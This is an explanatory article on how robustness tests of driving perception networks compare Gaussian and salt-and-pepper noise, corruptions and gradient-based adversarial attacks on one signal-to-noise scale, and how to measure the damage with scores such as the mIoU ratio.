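# Comparing the robustness of driving perception networks to noise and adversarial attacks on a single scale

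## What disturbs a driving network's input, and why are the disturbances hard to compare?

Driving perception networks are neural networks that turn images from a car's cameras into a description of the road, including which areas are drivable and where the vehicles and pedestrians are. Planning software uses that description to steer and brake. A network is robust to the extent that its output stays correct when something disturbs the image. The disturbance may be random, like the grain a sensor adds at night, or computed by an attacker to make a particular network fail. The strength of each kind is set differently, so test results for one are hard to compare with results for the other. Since 2020, some researchers have tried to put both on a single scale using the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the mean squared value of the image divided by that of the disturbance.

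### Tasks, datasets and the usual score

Object detection draws a box around each object in an image and names its class. Semantic segmentation assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel, which means more than half a million labels for an image of 1024 by 512 pixels. Image classification, the simplest of these tasks, gives the whole image one label, such as the type of a traffic sign in a cropped photograph.

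Three public datasets supply most of the images in this field. Cityscapes, from 2016, contains 5,000 street scenes from 50 cities, most of them German, with a class label for every pixel. Its organisers keep the test labels private, so researchers usually report results on the 500 validation images. KITTI comes from drives around Karlsruhe and serves many tasks, including depth estimation and detection; 200 of its images have public pixel labels. BDD100K, from the University of California, Berkeley, contains 100,000 video clips from American roads, many filmed at night or in bad weather. One frame per clip has bounding boxes, and 10,000 images have pixel labels. Ordinary driving datasets offer no control over the type and severity of a disturbance, as Aher (2026) points out in *DRIVE-C*, so researchers disturb clean images by computer.

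The standard score for segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class it takes the overlap between the predicted and the true region and divides it by the area that the two cover together. In terms of pixel counts:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

True positives (TP) are pixels of the class that the network got right, false positives (FP) are pixels that it wrongly gave to the class, and false negatives (FN) are pixels of the class that it missed. Suppose an image has only 100 pixels, of which 60 are road, 30 car and 10 person, and the network labels them like this:

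| True class | Predicted road | Predicted car | Predicted person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road (60) | 57 | 2 | 1 |
| Car (30) | 3 | 27 | 0 |
| Person (10) | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Road has 57 true positives, 7 false positives and 3 false negatives, so its IoU is 57/67, or 85.1%. The IoU is 27/33, or 81.8%, for car and 5/11, or 45.5%, for person. The mIoU is the average of the three, 70.8%, although the network labelled 89 of the 100 pixels correctly. Small classes count as much as large ones in this average, so missing half of a pedestrian lowers the mIoU far more than missing a strip of road. A real evaluation sums the counts over the whole validation set before dividing. Detection has a related score, mean average precision, which counts a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the true box passes a threshold.

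### Noise, corruptions and attacks

The clean image x is a list of d numbers between 0 and 255, one for each pixel in each of the three colour channels. A perturbation r is any change to that list, random or computed, and the network's input becomes x + r instead of x.

Gaussian noise draws every entry of r independently from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ:

r_j ~ N(0, σ²)

Salt-and-pepper noise leaves most pixels alone and turns a random fraction p of them black or white:

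x′_j = 0 with probability p/2, 255 with probability p/2, and x_j otherwise

Gaussian noise can appear in low light, and bit errors can produce a coloured version of salt-and-pepper noise (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*). Neither kind of noise depends on the network that will receive the image.

Corruption is the wider term for natural or simulated degradations, noise among them. Hendrycks and Dietterich built the best-known collection, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to photographs of everyday objects: kinds of noise, blur and weather, and digital faults such as JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity. No single formula covers them all. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and a common model of fog mixes the image with a uniform haze of brightness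 A, of which more shows through as the transmission t falls:

x′ = t · x + (1 − t) · A

An adversarial attack is a perturbation that someone computes to make a particular network fail. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, survey a decade of such attacks, including ones against traffic-sign recognition, vehicle detection and lane segmentation. The classical methods start from the gradient of the network's loss L, the number that training tries to make small. For every pixel value the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises when that value goes up slightly. Close to x the loss behaves almost like a straight-line function of r. An attacker who may move each value by at most ε therefore does best, on that approximation, by moving every value the full distance, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. This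 is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh after each one:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)) )

The projection Π returns any value that has moved more than ε from the original image, or left the range from 0 to 255, to the nearest allowed value. The straight-line approximation fails some distance away from x. PGD corrects for this by recomputing the gradient as it moves, which makes it the stronger attack at the same ε. Yan and Yin describe it as the de facto choice. An attacker without access to the target network can compute either attack on a substitute network and hope that it also works on the target.

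The limit ε applies to a norm of r, which measures its overall size. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute entry of r, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The perturbations (2, 2, 2, 2) and (4, 0, 0, 0) both have an L2 norm of 4, but their L∞ norms are 2 and 4. The two norms differ much more in real images. A colour image of 1024 by 512 pixels has 1,572,864 values, and an FGSM perturbation with ε = 1 changes each of them by one grey level, which nobody would notice. This perturbation has an L∞ norm of 1 but an L2 norm of about 1,254, almost five times that of changing a single value from black to white.

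### Parameters without a common unit

The settings in the following table are all plausible ones for a robustness test on images of that size.

| Perturbation | What the parameter fixes | Largest change to one value | Share of values changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 8 | Standard deviation | No fixed limit, typically about 40 | Nearly all |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, p = 1% | Fraction of altered pixels | Up to 255, depending on the image | About 1% |
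| FGSM, ε = 8 | Change per value | 8 | Nearly all |
| PGD, ε = 8 | Maximum change per value | 8 | Depends on steps and gradients |
| Blur, width of 2 pixels | Reach of the averaging | Depends on edges in the image | All except flat areas |
| JPEG compression, quality 30 | Encoder setting, lower is harsher | Depends on the image | Depends on the image |

Three of these rows contain an 8, but it does not mean the same thing in each. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 8, about a third of the values move by more than 8 grey levels and about one in twenty by more than 16, whereas under FGSM with ε = 8, no value moves by more than 8. Salt-and-pepper noise is even harder to compare, because its parameter sets how many pixels change but not how far each one moves. A pixel in a bright sky barely changes if it turns white, but moves by almost the full range of grey levels if it turns black.

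The definitions don't determine which fraction p is comparable to σ = 8. Matching the share of altered values would mean replacing nearly the entire picture with black and white dots. Matching the largest change to that of FGSM also fails, because a single speck usually changes a value by more than 8. Matching the sum of squared changes is possible, and the signal-to-noise ratio does this, but choosing it is a decision about how to define strength. Yan and Yin list ImageNet-C in their table of attacks as an L∞ method, although a severity level for fog or blur does not limit the change to any one pixel.

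Corruption benchmarks have no common unit of severity, so their makers use numbered levels that they set by judgement. Aher's DRIVE-C consists of short driving videos with 12 corruptions at five levels. All 12 share the preset severity values 0.08, 0.18, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75, which software translates into a density of rain, a width of blur or a shift in exposure, depending on the corruption. Aher also gives each clip a "sensor health" score, but computes it from the severity value and a fixed weight per corruption. The score therefore falls steadily from level 1 to level 5 by definition, which is no evidence about the images themselves. A baseline model that had to estimate the score from the frames alone provides better evidence. For underexposure, its average estimate fell from 0.353 at the mildest level to 0.059 at the harshest. For sensor noise, the estimates stayed nearly flat, and their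 correlation with the assigned score was slightly negative. The model was weak overall, which may partly explain this result. Still, it is hard to see in what sense level 5 underexposure equals level 5 sensor noise.

*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for networks that count people in crowds, also mixes units. Its light, moderate and high levels of Gaussian noise are standard deviations of 0.010, 0.025 and 0.050. For a faulty sensor, the same three levels set several parameters at once, including the fraction of stuck pixels, which rises from 0.00005 to 0.0002 to 0.0003. The effect of moving from light to high also varies by corruption. Blur in the far part of the scene increased the counting error by about 18% at the light level and 182% at the high level, while the difference between levels was much smaller for several other corruptions.

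Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, found the same problem within single benchmarks, and even between corruptions with the same name. Two widely used collections both contain a "Gaussian blur" with levels 1 to 5, but the levels do not correspond because one set was designed to stress networks and the other to produce evenly spaced steps for human viewers. Becker and colleagues measured how much each existing level changed the image, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which depends on the mean squared change; the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images; and a learned measure of perceptual difference. The ImageNet-C levels were unevenly spaced, and for some corruptions the measured distortion did not consistently increase with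 the level.

To make severity levels comparable, some benchmarks measure how much a corruption changes the image before setting its levels. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) does this for some of its corruptions, which take the depth of a scene into account. Their severities were initially not calibrated against the older two-dimensional set, so the paper adjusts each corruption that has a counterpart there until the average SSIM of the two matches at each level. This makes the two versions of motion blur comparable, but it does not make motion blur comparable with noise, because each new level is matched only to the old level for the same corruption.

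*RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for networks that estimate motion and depth, shows how hard it is to compare different types of corruption. Its corruptions were meant to look similarly strong, which led to an SSIM of 0.7 for colour changes, blur, weather and loss of quality, but 0.2 for noise. In a small study with 140 comparisons, participants agreed with the chosen strengths 87% of the time. If they are right, corruptions with equal SSIM do not look equally strong to people, and the difference had to be corrected by hand.

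Two disturbances that match on a physical quantity can still damage a network by different amounts. *AegisBench* (2026), which tests the detection of people in aerial search-and-rescue images, checks that a measurable property of the image changes steadily with each severity level. At level 3, its smoke and dust hazes leave almost the same contrast (0.0475 and 0.0489), but the detector YOLOv11 found 39% of the people through the smoke and 6% through the dust. *AegisBench* therefore does not use the property to compare different corruptions, and it does not claim that any severity level matches a real incident.

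### An early side-by-side test

Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018) compared such settings without converting them to a common scale in *nn-dependability-kit*, an open-source toolbox for gathering evidence that a driving network is safe. They report that a proprietary version helped to improve a highway-driving component at Audi. One test applies seven perturbations to each image in a dataset of German traffic signs and measures how much a classifier's confidence in the correct sign falls. On one image of an "end of no overtaking zone" sign, Gaussian noise cut the confidence from 100% to 16.6%. Over the whole dataset, the largest loss from haze or fog was close to zero. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the network was robust against haze and fog but needed improvement against snow and the adversarial attack FGSM.

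Were the seven equally strong? The paper's text gives no strength for any of them and describes no step that would have matched them. The test grew out of a metric that Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, had defined a few months earlier:

M = average over all images of min_i [ NN(T_i(x, ε)) − NN(x) ]

NN(x) is the network's confidence in the right answer, and T_1, T_2, ... are the transformations under test. For each image, the metric keeps the largest loss of confidence. In one example, FGSM did the most harm of three perturbations, lowering the confidence in a car by 0.22, from 0.91 to 0.69. Rotation, distortion and FGSM all receive the same ε, but a rotation needs an angle and FGSM needs a change in pixel value, so using the same symbol for both does not make them equally strong.

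The tool also had a problem with units. In March 2019, Cheng opened an issue on the project's GitHub page, under the account dependable-ai, asking that the perturbation test support images scaled from 0 to 1 as well as from 0 to 256. An ε of 8 is a faint change on the 0-to-256 scale but eight times the full range of the 0-to-1 scale. Another issue from the same month reports that the tool generated snow incorrectly. Both issues were still listed in 2024. Snow was one of the two weaknesses the paper singled out, but it is unclear whether the faulty code produced the published result.

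If the strengths were not matched, the ranking of the seven perturbations combines the network's sensitivity to each one with how strongly the tool applied it, and the two effects can't be separated afterwards. The near-zero loss under haze may mean that the classifier copes well with haze, or that the haze was thin. A denser setting could have reversed the advice about what to improve. The problem is worse for the older metric, which takes the largest loss over a list of transformations and so tends to select whichever one had the harshest setting. The results therefore can't show that this network is weaker against attacks than against fog. An engineer can still run the same seven perturbations at the same settings on two versions of a network to learn which version holds up better against each.

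### Strength, damage, and average against worst case

Measuring disturbances in a common unit of strength would fix the strength problem in the traffic-sign test, but two other difficulties would remain and need separate treatment.

One difficulty is measuring the damage a perturbation does. Networks start from different scores on clean images, so the score under a perturbation reflects general quality as well as robustness. If noise lowers one segmentation network's mIoU from 80% to 40% and another's from 60% to 36%, the first still scores higher. But it has lost 40 points, compared with 24 for the second, and kept half of its clean mIoU, compared with three fifths. Which network is more robust depends on which of these measures is used. Hendrycks and Dietterich found the same problem with real classifiers. ResNet-50, from 2015, made far fewer errors on corrupted images than AlexNet, from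 2012, but it also made far fewer on clean images, 23.9% against 43.5%. When they counted only the errors that corruption added, the progress from AlexNet to the ResNet family vanished, and the newer networks even looked slightly worse. One way to account for the starting score is the mIoU ratio, the share of its clean mIoU that a network keeps under a perturbation.

The other difficulty lies in what a test result describes. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruptions as an average, the expected accuracy over a set C of corruptions c, weighted roughly by how often each occurs in the world:

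E_(c~C) [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

Here f is the classifier and y the correct label. Robustness to attacks is a minimum, the accuracy that remains under the most harmful perturbation δ smaller than some budget b:

min_(‖δ‖ < b) P( f(x + δ) = y )

The minimum is taken over all perturbations within the budget, including those that would never arise by chance. FGSM and PGD search for this minimum but aren't guaranteed to find it, so a better search may find a lower score than the one a test reports. A noise test instead estimates the average score under random noise, and this estimate becomes more stable as the number of images grows. Using the same signal-to-noise ratio in both tests makes the perturbations equal in power, but it still compares an average over random noise with the result of a search for the worst case.

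## How does the signal-to-noise ratio put noise and attacks on one scale?

Noise and adversarial attacks both change pixel values, so either can be measured by squaring those changes and adding them up. *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training* (Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt, 2020) uses a scale based on that sum. The paper is mainly about a training method in which a segmentation network also learns to estimate depth from unlabelled video. To test whether the method made the network more robust, Klingner and colleagues disturbed its input with Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise and two gradient-based attacks, FGSM and PGD, and they had to set the strengths so that the four results could be compared.

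### The definition

Write ‖x‖² for the sum of all squared values in the image and ‖r‖² for the same sum over the perturbation. Klingner and colleagues define the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) as

SNR = E(‖x‖²) / E(‖r‖²)

where E is the expected value, an average over the images and, for random noise, over the draws as well. An image with height H, width W and C colour channels has HWC values. The perturbation strength is the root mean square of the changes to them:

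ε = √( E(‖r‖²) / (HWC) )

Let X be the root mean square of the image values themselves. Dividing the top and the bottom of the first formula by HWC gives

SNR = X² / ε²

X depends only on the images, so two perturbations of the same images with the same ε also have the same SNR. A tester who wants equal ratios only has to match ε. The whole argument for comparability is this piece of algebra, which no experiment can refute but which does not establish how much harm the two perturbations do.

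The strength ε is the L2 norm of the perturbation divided by √(HWC), which removes the effect of image size. If every value changes by one grey level, doubling the height and width of the image doubles the L2 norm, but ε stays at 1.

Engineers usually state the ratio in decibels:

SNR in dB = 10 · log10(X² / ε²) = 20 · log10(X / ε)

For an image with X = 100, the ratio at ε = 8 is (100/8)² = 156.25, or 21.9 dB. At ε = 16 it is 39.1, or 15.9 dB. Each doubling of ε lowers the ratio by about 6 dB.

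Becker and colleagues compared corruption levels using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which replaces X with the largest possible value, 255. At ε = 8, this ratio is 30.1 dB for every image, bright or dark. Fixing ε is therefore the same as fixing the peak ratio, but it fixes the ordinary ratio only if X stays the same.

### Images of different brightness

The main figure of the 2020 paper has one panel for each of the four perturbations, with curves for both Cityscapes and KITTI in every panel. According to the caption, all the panels can be compared because equal ε always means equal SNR. This is true for Cityscapes curves in different panels, but for a Cityscapes curve and a KITTI curve it is true only if the two datasets have the same X. If X were 100 for one and 80 for the other (invented figures), ε = 8 would mean 21.9 dB in the first and 20.0 dB in the second.

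Individual images can differ far more than dataset averages do. A night scene with X = 50 has the same SNR at ε = 8 as a daytime scene with X = 100 at ε = 16. In a dataset with many night recordings, such as BDD100K, a single ε therefore produces a wide range of SNRs.

X also mixes brightness with contrast, since X² is the squared mean of the image plus its squared standard deviation. An image with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 60 has X = 100, and 64% of its power comes from the mean alone. A blank grey image with the value 100 everywhere has the same X but contains nothing to segment. Many networks subtract a mean before they process an image, and Klingner and colleagues also normalise their inputs to zero mean. Removing the mean before computing the ratio would lower it from 21.9 dB to 17.5 dB for the first image at ε = 8. Anyone who quotes a ratio in decibels therefore needs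 to say how they measured the signal. ε is safer to quote because subtracting a mean does not change it.

A tester can also fix the ratio for each image and let ε vary. Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022), at the same laboratory at the Technische Universität Braunschweig, did this in *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, using segmentation outputs rather than camera images. They trained a segmentation network together with a second network that rebuilds the photograph from the segmentation. Faint traces of the photograph tend to survive in the segmentation output and make the rebuilding too easy, so they added noise to destroy these traces. They tried three kinds of noise, including Gaussian noise and quantisation noise, which is the error from rounding each value to one of a few allowed levels. For quantisation with 4, 3, 2 and 1 bits, they measured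 ratios of 21.02, 14.50, 7.38 and −0.55 dB. They then set Gaussian noise to the same four ratios by computing a separate standard deviation for each image. The Gaussian noise therefore had exactly the chosen ratio in every image, while the quantisation noise had it only on average.

Such a match is easy to get wrong, as their printed formula for the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise shows. The noise changes all 20 values at each pixel of the segmentation output, one per class, but the formula divides by the number of pixels instead of the number of pixels times 20. If the experiments followed the formula, the Gaussian noise had 20 times the intended power, an error of 13 dB. This could explain part of the gap in mIoU with two bits, where training with quantisation noise led to 45.1% and training with Gaussian noise at nominally the same ratio led to 38.9%. The definition from 2020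 avoids the problem because it counts every colour channel of every pixel.

### Gaussian noise and FGSM

Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ² fits the scale directly, with ε = σ, because the expected square of each entry is σ². The ε of a single noise pattern deviates from σ, but an image of 1024 by 512 pixels has so many values that the typical deviation is about 0.06%.

In FGSM, every entry of r is either +ε or −ε, so every square is ε² and the root mean square is ε. (A value whose gradient is exactly zero does not change, but this should be rare.) Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, state the same result as an L2 norm of √d · ε for an image with d values, ignoring the limits of the pixel range.

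The result holds only for the plain version of the attack. A common variant starts from a random point within ±ε of the image, takes one step of size α along the sign of the gradient, and pulls any value that has gone too far back to the limit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion derive its expected power, which corresponds to a root mean square of

√( −α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3 )

With ε = 8 and the commonly recommended step of 1.25 · ε = 10, random-start FGSM has an RMS perturbation of 7.1, so its SNR is 1 dB higher than an RMS of 8 would give. *Make Some Noise* (2022) studies another variant, which adds random noise first and does not clip the result back to within ε. It proves that this variant has a larger expected squared norm than plain FGSM, which in turn has a larger one than the random-start version. Three tests that all report "FGSM, ε = 8" can therefore have three different SNRs.

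### Salt-and-pepper noise

The fraction f of altered pixels alone does not determine the strength of salt-and-pepper noise, so Klingner and colleagues perturb the image first, subtract the original to get r, and compute ε from r. They treat salt-and-pepper noise as the only perturbation whose strength a tester cannot set in advance.

A short calculation gives the expected result. A value v moves by v if it turns black and by 255 − v if it turns white. Both are equally likely, so the mean squared change of an altered value is

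( v² + (255 − v)² ) / 2 = 127.5² + (v − 127.5)²

Over the whole image, this gives

ε² = f · ( 127.5² + average of (x_j − 127.5)² )

In a uniform mid-grey image, the second term is zero, so ε = 127.5 · √f. An ε of 8 then corresponds to f = (8/127.5)², or about 0.4% of the pixels, and an ε of 16 corresponds to about 1.6%.

Every other image needs fewer altered pixels. The image with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 60 has ε = 148.7 · √f, so altering 0.29% of its pixels is enough for ε = 8. In an image with only pure black and pure white pixels, half of the altered pixels are set to the value they already had, but the rest change by the full 255 grey levels, so 0.20% is enough. A tester who knows an image's mean and standard deviation can therefore choose f in advance to come close to any ε.

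The next table converts the seven strengths used in the 2020 paper. The last column gives the number of altered pixels in a 1024 by 512 mid-grey image.

| Strength ε | SNR if X = 100 | Peak SNR | Salt-and-pepper pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 52.0 dB | 60.2 dB | 2 |
| 0.5 | 46.0 dB | 54.2 dB | 8 |
| 1 | 40.0 dB | 48.1 dB | 32 |
| 2 | 34.0 dB | 42.1 dB | 129 |
| 4 | 28.0 dB | 36.1 dB | 516 |
| 8 | 21.9 dB | 30.1 dB | 2,064 |
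| 16 | 15.9 dB | 24.0 dB | 8,256 |

At the weakest setting, salt-and-pepper noise changes an average of two pixels in half a million, while FGSM at the same strength moves every value by a quarter of a grey level. An average this low is a poor guide to individual images. If every pixel has the same independent chance of changing, about 13% of images will have no changed pixels. The scale becomes reliable for this kind of noise only when the number of changed pixels reaches the hundreds.

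With this conversion, we can also compare types of noise whose raw parameters are not directly comparable. On a mid-grey image, salt-and-pepper noise that alters 1% of the pixels has ε = 12.75, so it is about 4 dB stronger than Gaussian noise with σ = 8.

We can measure ε after applying any corruption that leaves the image the same size. The simple fog model, with haze of brightness A and transmission t, changes each value by (1 − t)(A − x_j), so ε is (1 − t) times the root mean square of A − x_j. For the example image with A = 200, ε is 8 when 1 − t is about 0.06. Having the same ε does not necessarily mean that this haze is as severe as noise with σ = 8.

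### PGD

PGD keeps every change within ±ε but does not force any change to reach that limit, so the root mean square of the changes can be anything up to ε. The 2020 paper derives the strength of FGSM explicitly, then introduces PGD as an iterative version of FGSM and plots both against the same ε. For PGD, the derivation proves only that the strength is at most ε.

*Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2021) measured this shortfall on networks that classify everyday photographs, using the same root mean square. With changes of up to 16 grey levels allowed, PGD reached only about 7, which made it about 7 dB weaker than its limit implied. Variants with momentum, which carry part of the previous step over into the next, reached about 12, a shortfall of about 2.5 dB. FGSM reached the maximum.

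The shortfall of 7 is probably at the high end of the possible range. Chen and colleagues stopped each attack once the attacked network's loss reached a fixed level, so some pixel values may not have reached the limit. Their printed update also adds the gradient itself instead of its sign, so pixel values with small gradients hardly change. They similarly attribute the low figure to gradients that are very large at a few pixels and small at most others.

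Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, found almost the opposite. They ran PGD to convergence on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with a limit of 8 grey levels, and most changes were exactly +8 or −8. Larger photographs gave similar results. This is what the straight-line approximation behind FGSM predicts, because the best perturbation under that approximation moves every value by the full limit. *GreedyPixel* (2025) reports an intermediate result: in successful attacks with a limit of 4 grey levels, 70.43% of the changes were at the limit. Even if all the others had been zero, the root mean square would have been 84% of ε, so it was at most 1.5 dB below ε.

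These results are compatible if the shortfall depends on how long the attack runs and how large its steps are. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, gives both settings and still uses the scale from 2020. Its method detects perturbed images by looking for inconsistencies in a network's output. Its PGD attack takes 10 steps of ε/4. A value whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the limit after four steps and stays there. If the signs were random at every step, the perturbation, starting from the clean image, would have a root mean square of 0.62 · ε after ten steps, or 4.1 dB less than the label. The true figure probably lies between these two cases, but it would have to be measured.

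The same paper includes an attack that tries to change the label of every pixel the network recognises as part of a car. It takes 60 steps of one grey level at every ε. One step reaches the limit at ε = 1, but a pixel value needs at least 16 steps in one direction to reach it at ε = 16. The attack's shortfall may therefore grow with ε, which would distort the shape of its curve as well as its position.

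The error makes PGD look less harmful relative to noise than it is. A PGD result plotted at ε = 8 may really belong at 6 or 7, which means the attack did its damage with less power than the plot suggests. Calculating ε from the finished perturbation, as Klingner and colleagues do for salt-and-pepper noise, would remove the error and take almost no extra computation.

Some evidence also suggests that the root mean square is worth matching. Chen and colleagues compared seven ways of computing the attack, all with the largest change limited to 16, on how well the perturbed images fooled nine networks other than the one attacked. Methods with a larger root mean square generally did better. When all seven stopped at a root mean square of 15 instead, their success rates became nearly the same. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both the largest change and the root mean square. They tested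 only closely related attacks on classifiers, so their results do not show that noise and attacks of equal power are equally harmful.

### Clipping

Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 255, so software cuts off whatever a perturbation pushes beyond that range. Rauber and Bethge (2020) point out in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* that this clipping makes the perturbation smaller than intended, whether it is random noise or an attack.

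At a pixel that is already pure white, clipping removes every upward change. Half of all Gaussian draws are positive, so the pixel keeps half of the noise power. If 10% of the values in an image are pure black or pure white, the total power falls by 5%, and noise with a nominal ε of 8 has an actual ε of 7.8. This is a loss of only 0.2 dB, compared with 3 dB in an entirely black image. Clipping therefore matters little in daylight, but it could matter in night scenes or against a glaring sky. FGSM loses the same share of its power if its signs are evenly split at those pixels, and more if most of them point out of the range. Salt-and-pepper noise loses nothing, because its values are already at the ends of the range.

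Rauber and Bethge also provide a correction. Making the perturbation larger restores the power lost to clipping but causes more clipping, so earlier software searched for the right scaling factor by trial and error. Rauber and Bethge's algorithm computes it exactly. Each value contributes its full squared change until it reaches the end of the range, and a fixed amount after that. The total is therefore piecewise linear in the square of the scaling factor, so a program can solve for the factor directly. For example, adding 8 to both values of a two-value image, 250 and 100, clips the first at 255, so the root mean square change is 6.7 instead of 8. Raising the intended change to 10.15 brings it back to 8.

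This works well for noise but creates a conflict for FGSM and PGD, because the second value has now moved by more than the 8 grey levels that the attack allows. An attack that limits how far each value can change cannot always reach the full power. A tester then has to choose between keeping the limit and matching the power, or else report the power that remains.

Görnhardt and colleagues write the clipping into their definition. Their image values run from 0 to 1, and the perturbed image is

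x_ε = max( min( x + r, 1 ), 0 )

They compute ε by applying the 2020 formula to r. For Gaussian noise and the attacks, ε is the strength before clipping, which may be slightly higher than the strength that reaches the network. For salt-and-pepper noise, ε is the strength that reaches the network.

The change of range does not affect the SNR, because it divides both x and r by 255, but it does affect ε. The paper lists strengths from 1 to 16, and from 0.25 to 16 for object detection, yet no perturbation on a scale from 0 to 1 can have a root mean square above 1. The strengths make sense only as grey levels, which the software has to divide by 255, so ε = 8 becomes about 0.031. The step of 1/255 in the attack on cars fits this reading. Anyone reproducing the tests has to supply the conversion, and a mistake in it would be the same kind of error that led Cheng to request support for both ranges.

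### Rounding to whole grey levels

Cameras and image files usually store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but a network can accept fractions. Rounding to whole numbers removes any FGSM perturbation smaller than half a grey level. At ε = 0.25, for example, FGSM changes a value of 100 to 100.25 or 99.75, and both round back to 100. Rounding strengthens perturbations between half a grey level and one, so a change of 0.6 becomes a change of 1.

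Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 largely survives rounding. About 4.6% of its draws exceed half a grey level, and rounding turns each of these into a full step up or down, so the rounded noise has a root mean square of 0.21. Salt-and-pepper noise does not change, because 0 and 255 are whole numbers. These figures are calculated from the definitions, not measured. At a nominal strength of 0.25, saving the image as an 8-bit file removes one of the perturbations and leaves the others almost intact, so the scale is unreliable at its lower end for such files.

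The 2020 experiments cannot have included such rounding. At ε = 0.25, FGSM reduced the mIoU of the network without depth training to 63.8% of its clean value, but rounding to the nearest grey level would have restored the clean image. The result therefore applies to an attacker who can alter the numbers inside the computer, after the camera has delivered its picture. An attacker limited to a stored 8-bit image must change each altered value by at least one grey level, although changing only some of the values would still give an ε below 1.

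## How should damage be measured when networks differ on clean images?

Klingner and colleagues consider it unreasonable to compare networks by their absolute scores under perturbation when their clean scores differ, so they use the mIoU ratio:

Q = mIoU on perturbed images / mIoU on clean images

Q is 100% if the perturbation does no harm and 0% if the network gets nothing right under it. It is a ratio for the whole test set, not an average of ratios for individual images.

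### Where the ratio comes from

Earlier work on image classification used the same idea. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) compared versions of one classifier with half to twice the usual number of filters in each layer. They measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy, because the larger versions were more accurate on clean images.

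A ratio of accuracy on attacked images to accuracy on clean images above 1 is a sign of a faulty test, because an attack should not help the network. A network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on FGSM images scored 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% on FGSM images with ε = 8, a ratio of 1.16. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and it changes the image in such a regular way that the network had learned to recognise the label from the change. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. It disappeared when the attack took several steps or did not use the correct label.

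*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) adapted the ratio to segmentation and called it the "IoU Ratio". The paper tested attacks on eight types of network, using Cityscapes and a set of everyday photographs, with ε from 0.25 to 32. The networks usually ranked the same by ratio as by absolute score. This is unsurprising because most of them had similar clean scores on the everyday photographs, and dividing by similar numbers rarely changes an order. The agreement is therefore little help in choosing between the measures when clean scores are far apart.

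For object detection, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, first average the score P over 15 corruptions c and five severity levels s, and then divide by the clean score:

mPC = average over c and s of P_(c,s)

rPC = mPC / P_clean

They call these the mean and the relative performance under corruption. Two benchmarks for three-dimensional driving perception use the ratio as well. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Robo3D*, tested networks that process laser scans, and Xie, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *RoboBEV*, tested networks that turn camera images into a map of the surroundings seen from above. Both define a resilience rate for each corruption i with three severity levels l:

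RR_i = (P_(i,1) + P_(i,2) + P_(i,3)) / (3 · P_clean)

The mean resilience rate (mRR) is the mean of RR_i over all corruptions. Every RR_i has the same clean score as its denominator, so averaging the ratios gives the same result as dividing the average score by the clean score. mRR and rPC are therefore the same measure, and Q is that measure for a single perturbation at a single strength.

### Two networks and five measures

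The alternatives to the ratio either leave out the clean score, subtract it, or bring in a reference network. Hendrycks and Dietterich use the reference to allow for some corruptions being harder than others. Their corruption error adds up a classifier's error rates E over five severity levels and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

CE_c = Σ_s E_(s,c) / Σ_s E_(s,c)^AlexNet

The mean over 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE). Lower is better, and AlexNet itself has 100%. The relative version counts only the errors that the corruption added:

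Relative CE_c = Σ_s (E_(s,c) − E_clean) / Σ_s (E_(s,c)^AlexNet − E_clean^AlexNet)

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Kamann and Rother (2019) adapt both formulas to segmentation by replacing the error rate with 1 − mIoU. They call the results corruption degradation (CD) and relative corruption degradation (rCD).

Suppose a perturbation lowers network A's mIoU from 80% to 48% and network B's from 60% to 42%. A reference network falls from 50% to 20%. (All of these figures are invented.)

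| Measure | Calculation for A | A | B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | 48 | 48% | 42% | A |
| Absolute drop | 80 − 48 | 32 points | 18 points | B |
| Ratio (Q, rPC, resilience rate) | 48 / 80 | 60% | 70% | B |
| Corruption error or degradation | (100 − 48) / (100 − 20) | 65% | 72.5% | A |
| Relative corruption error or degradation | (80 − 48) / (50 − 20) | 106.7% | 60% | B |

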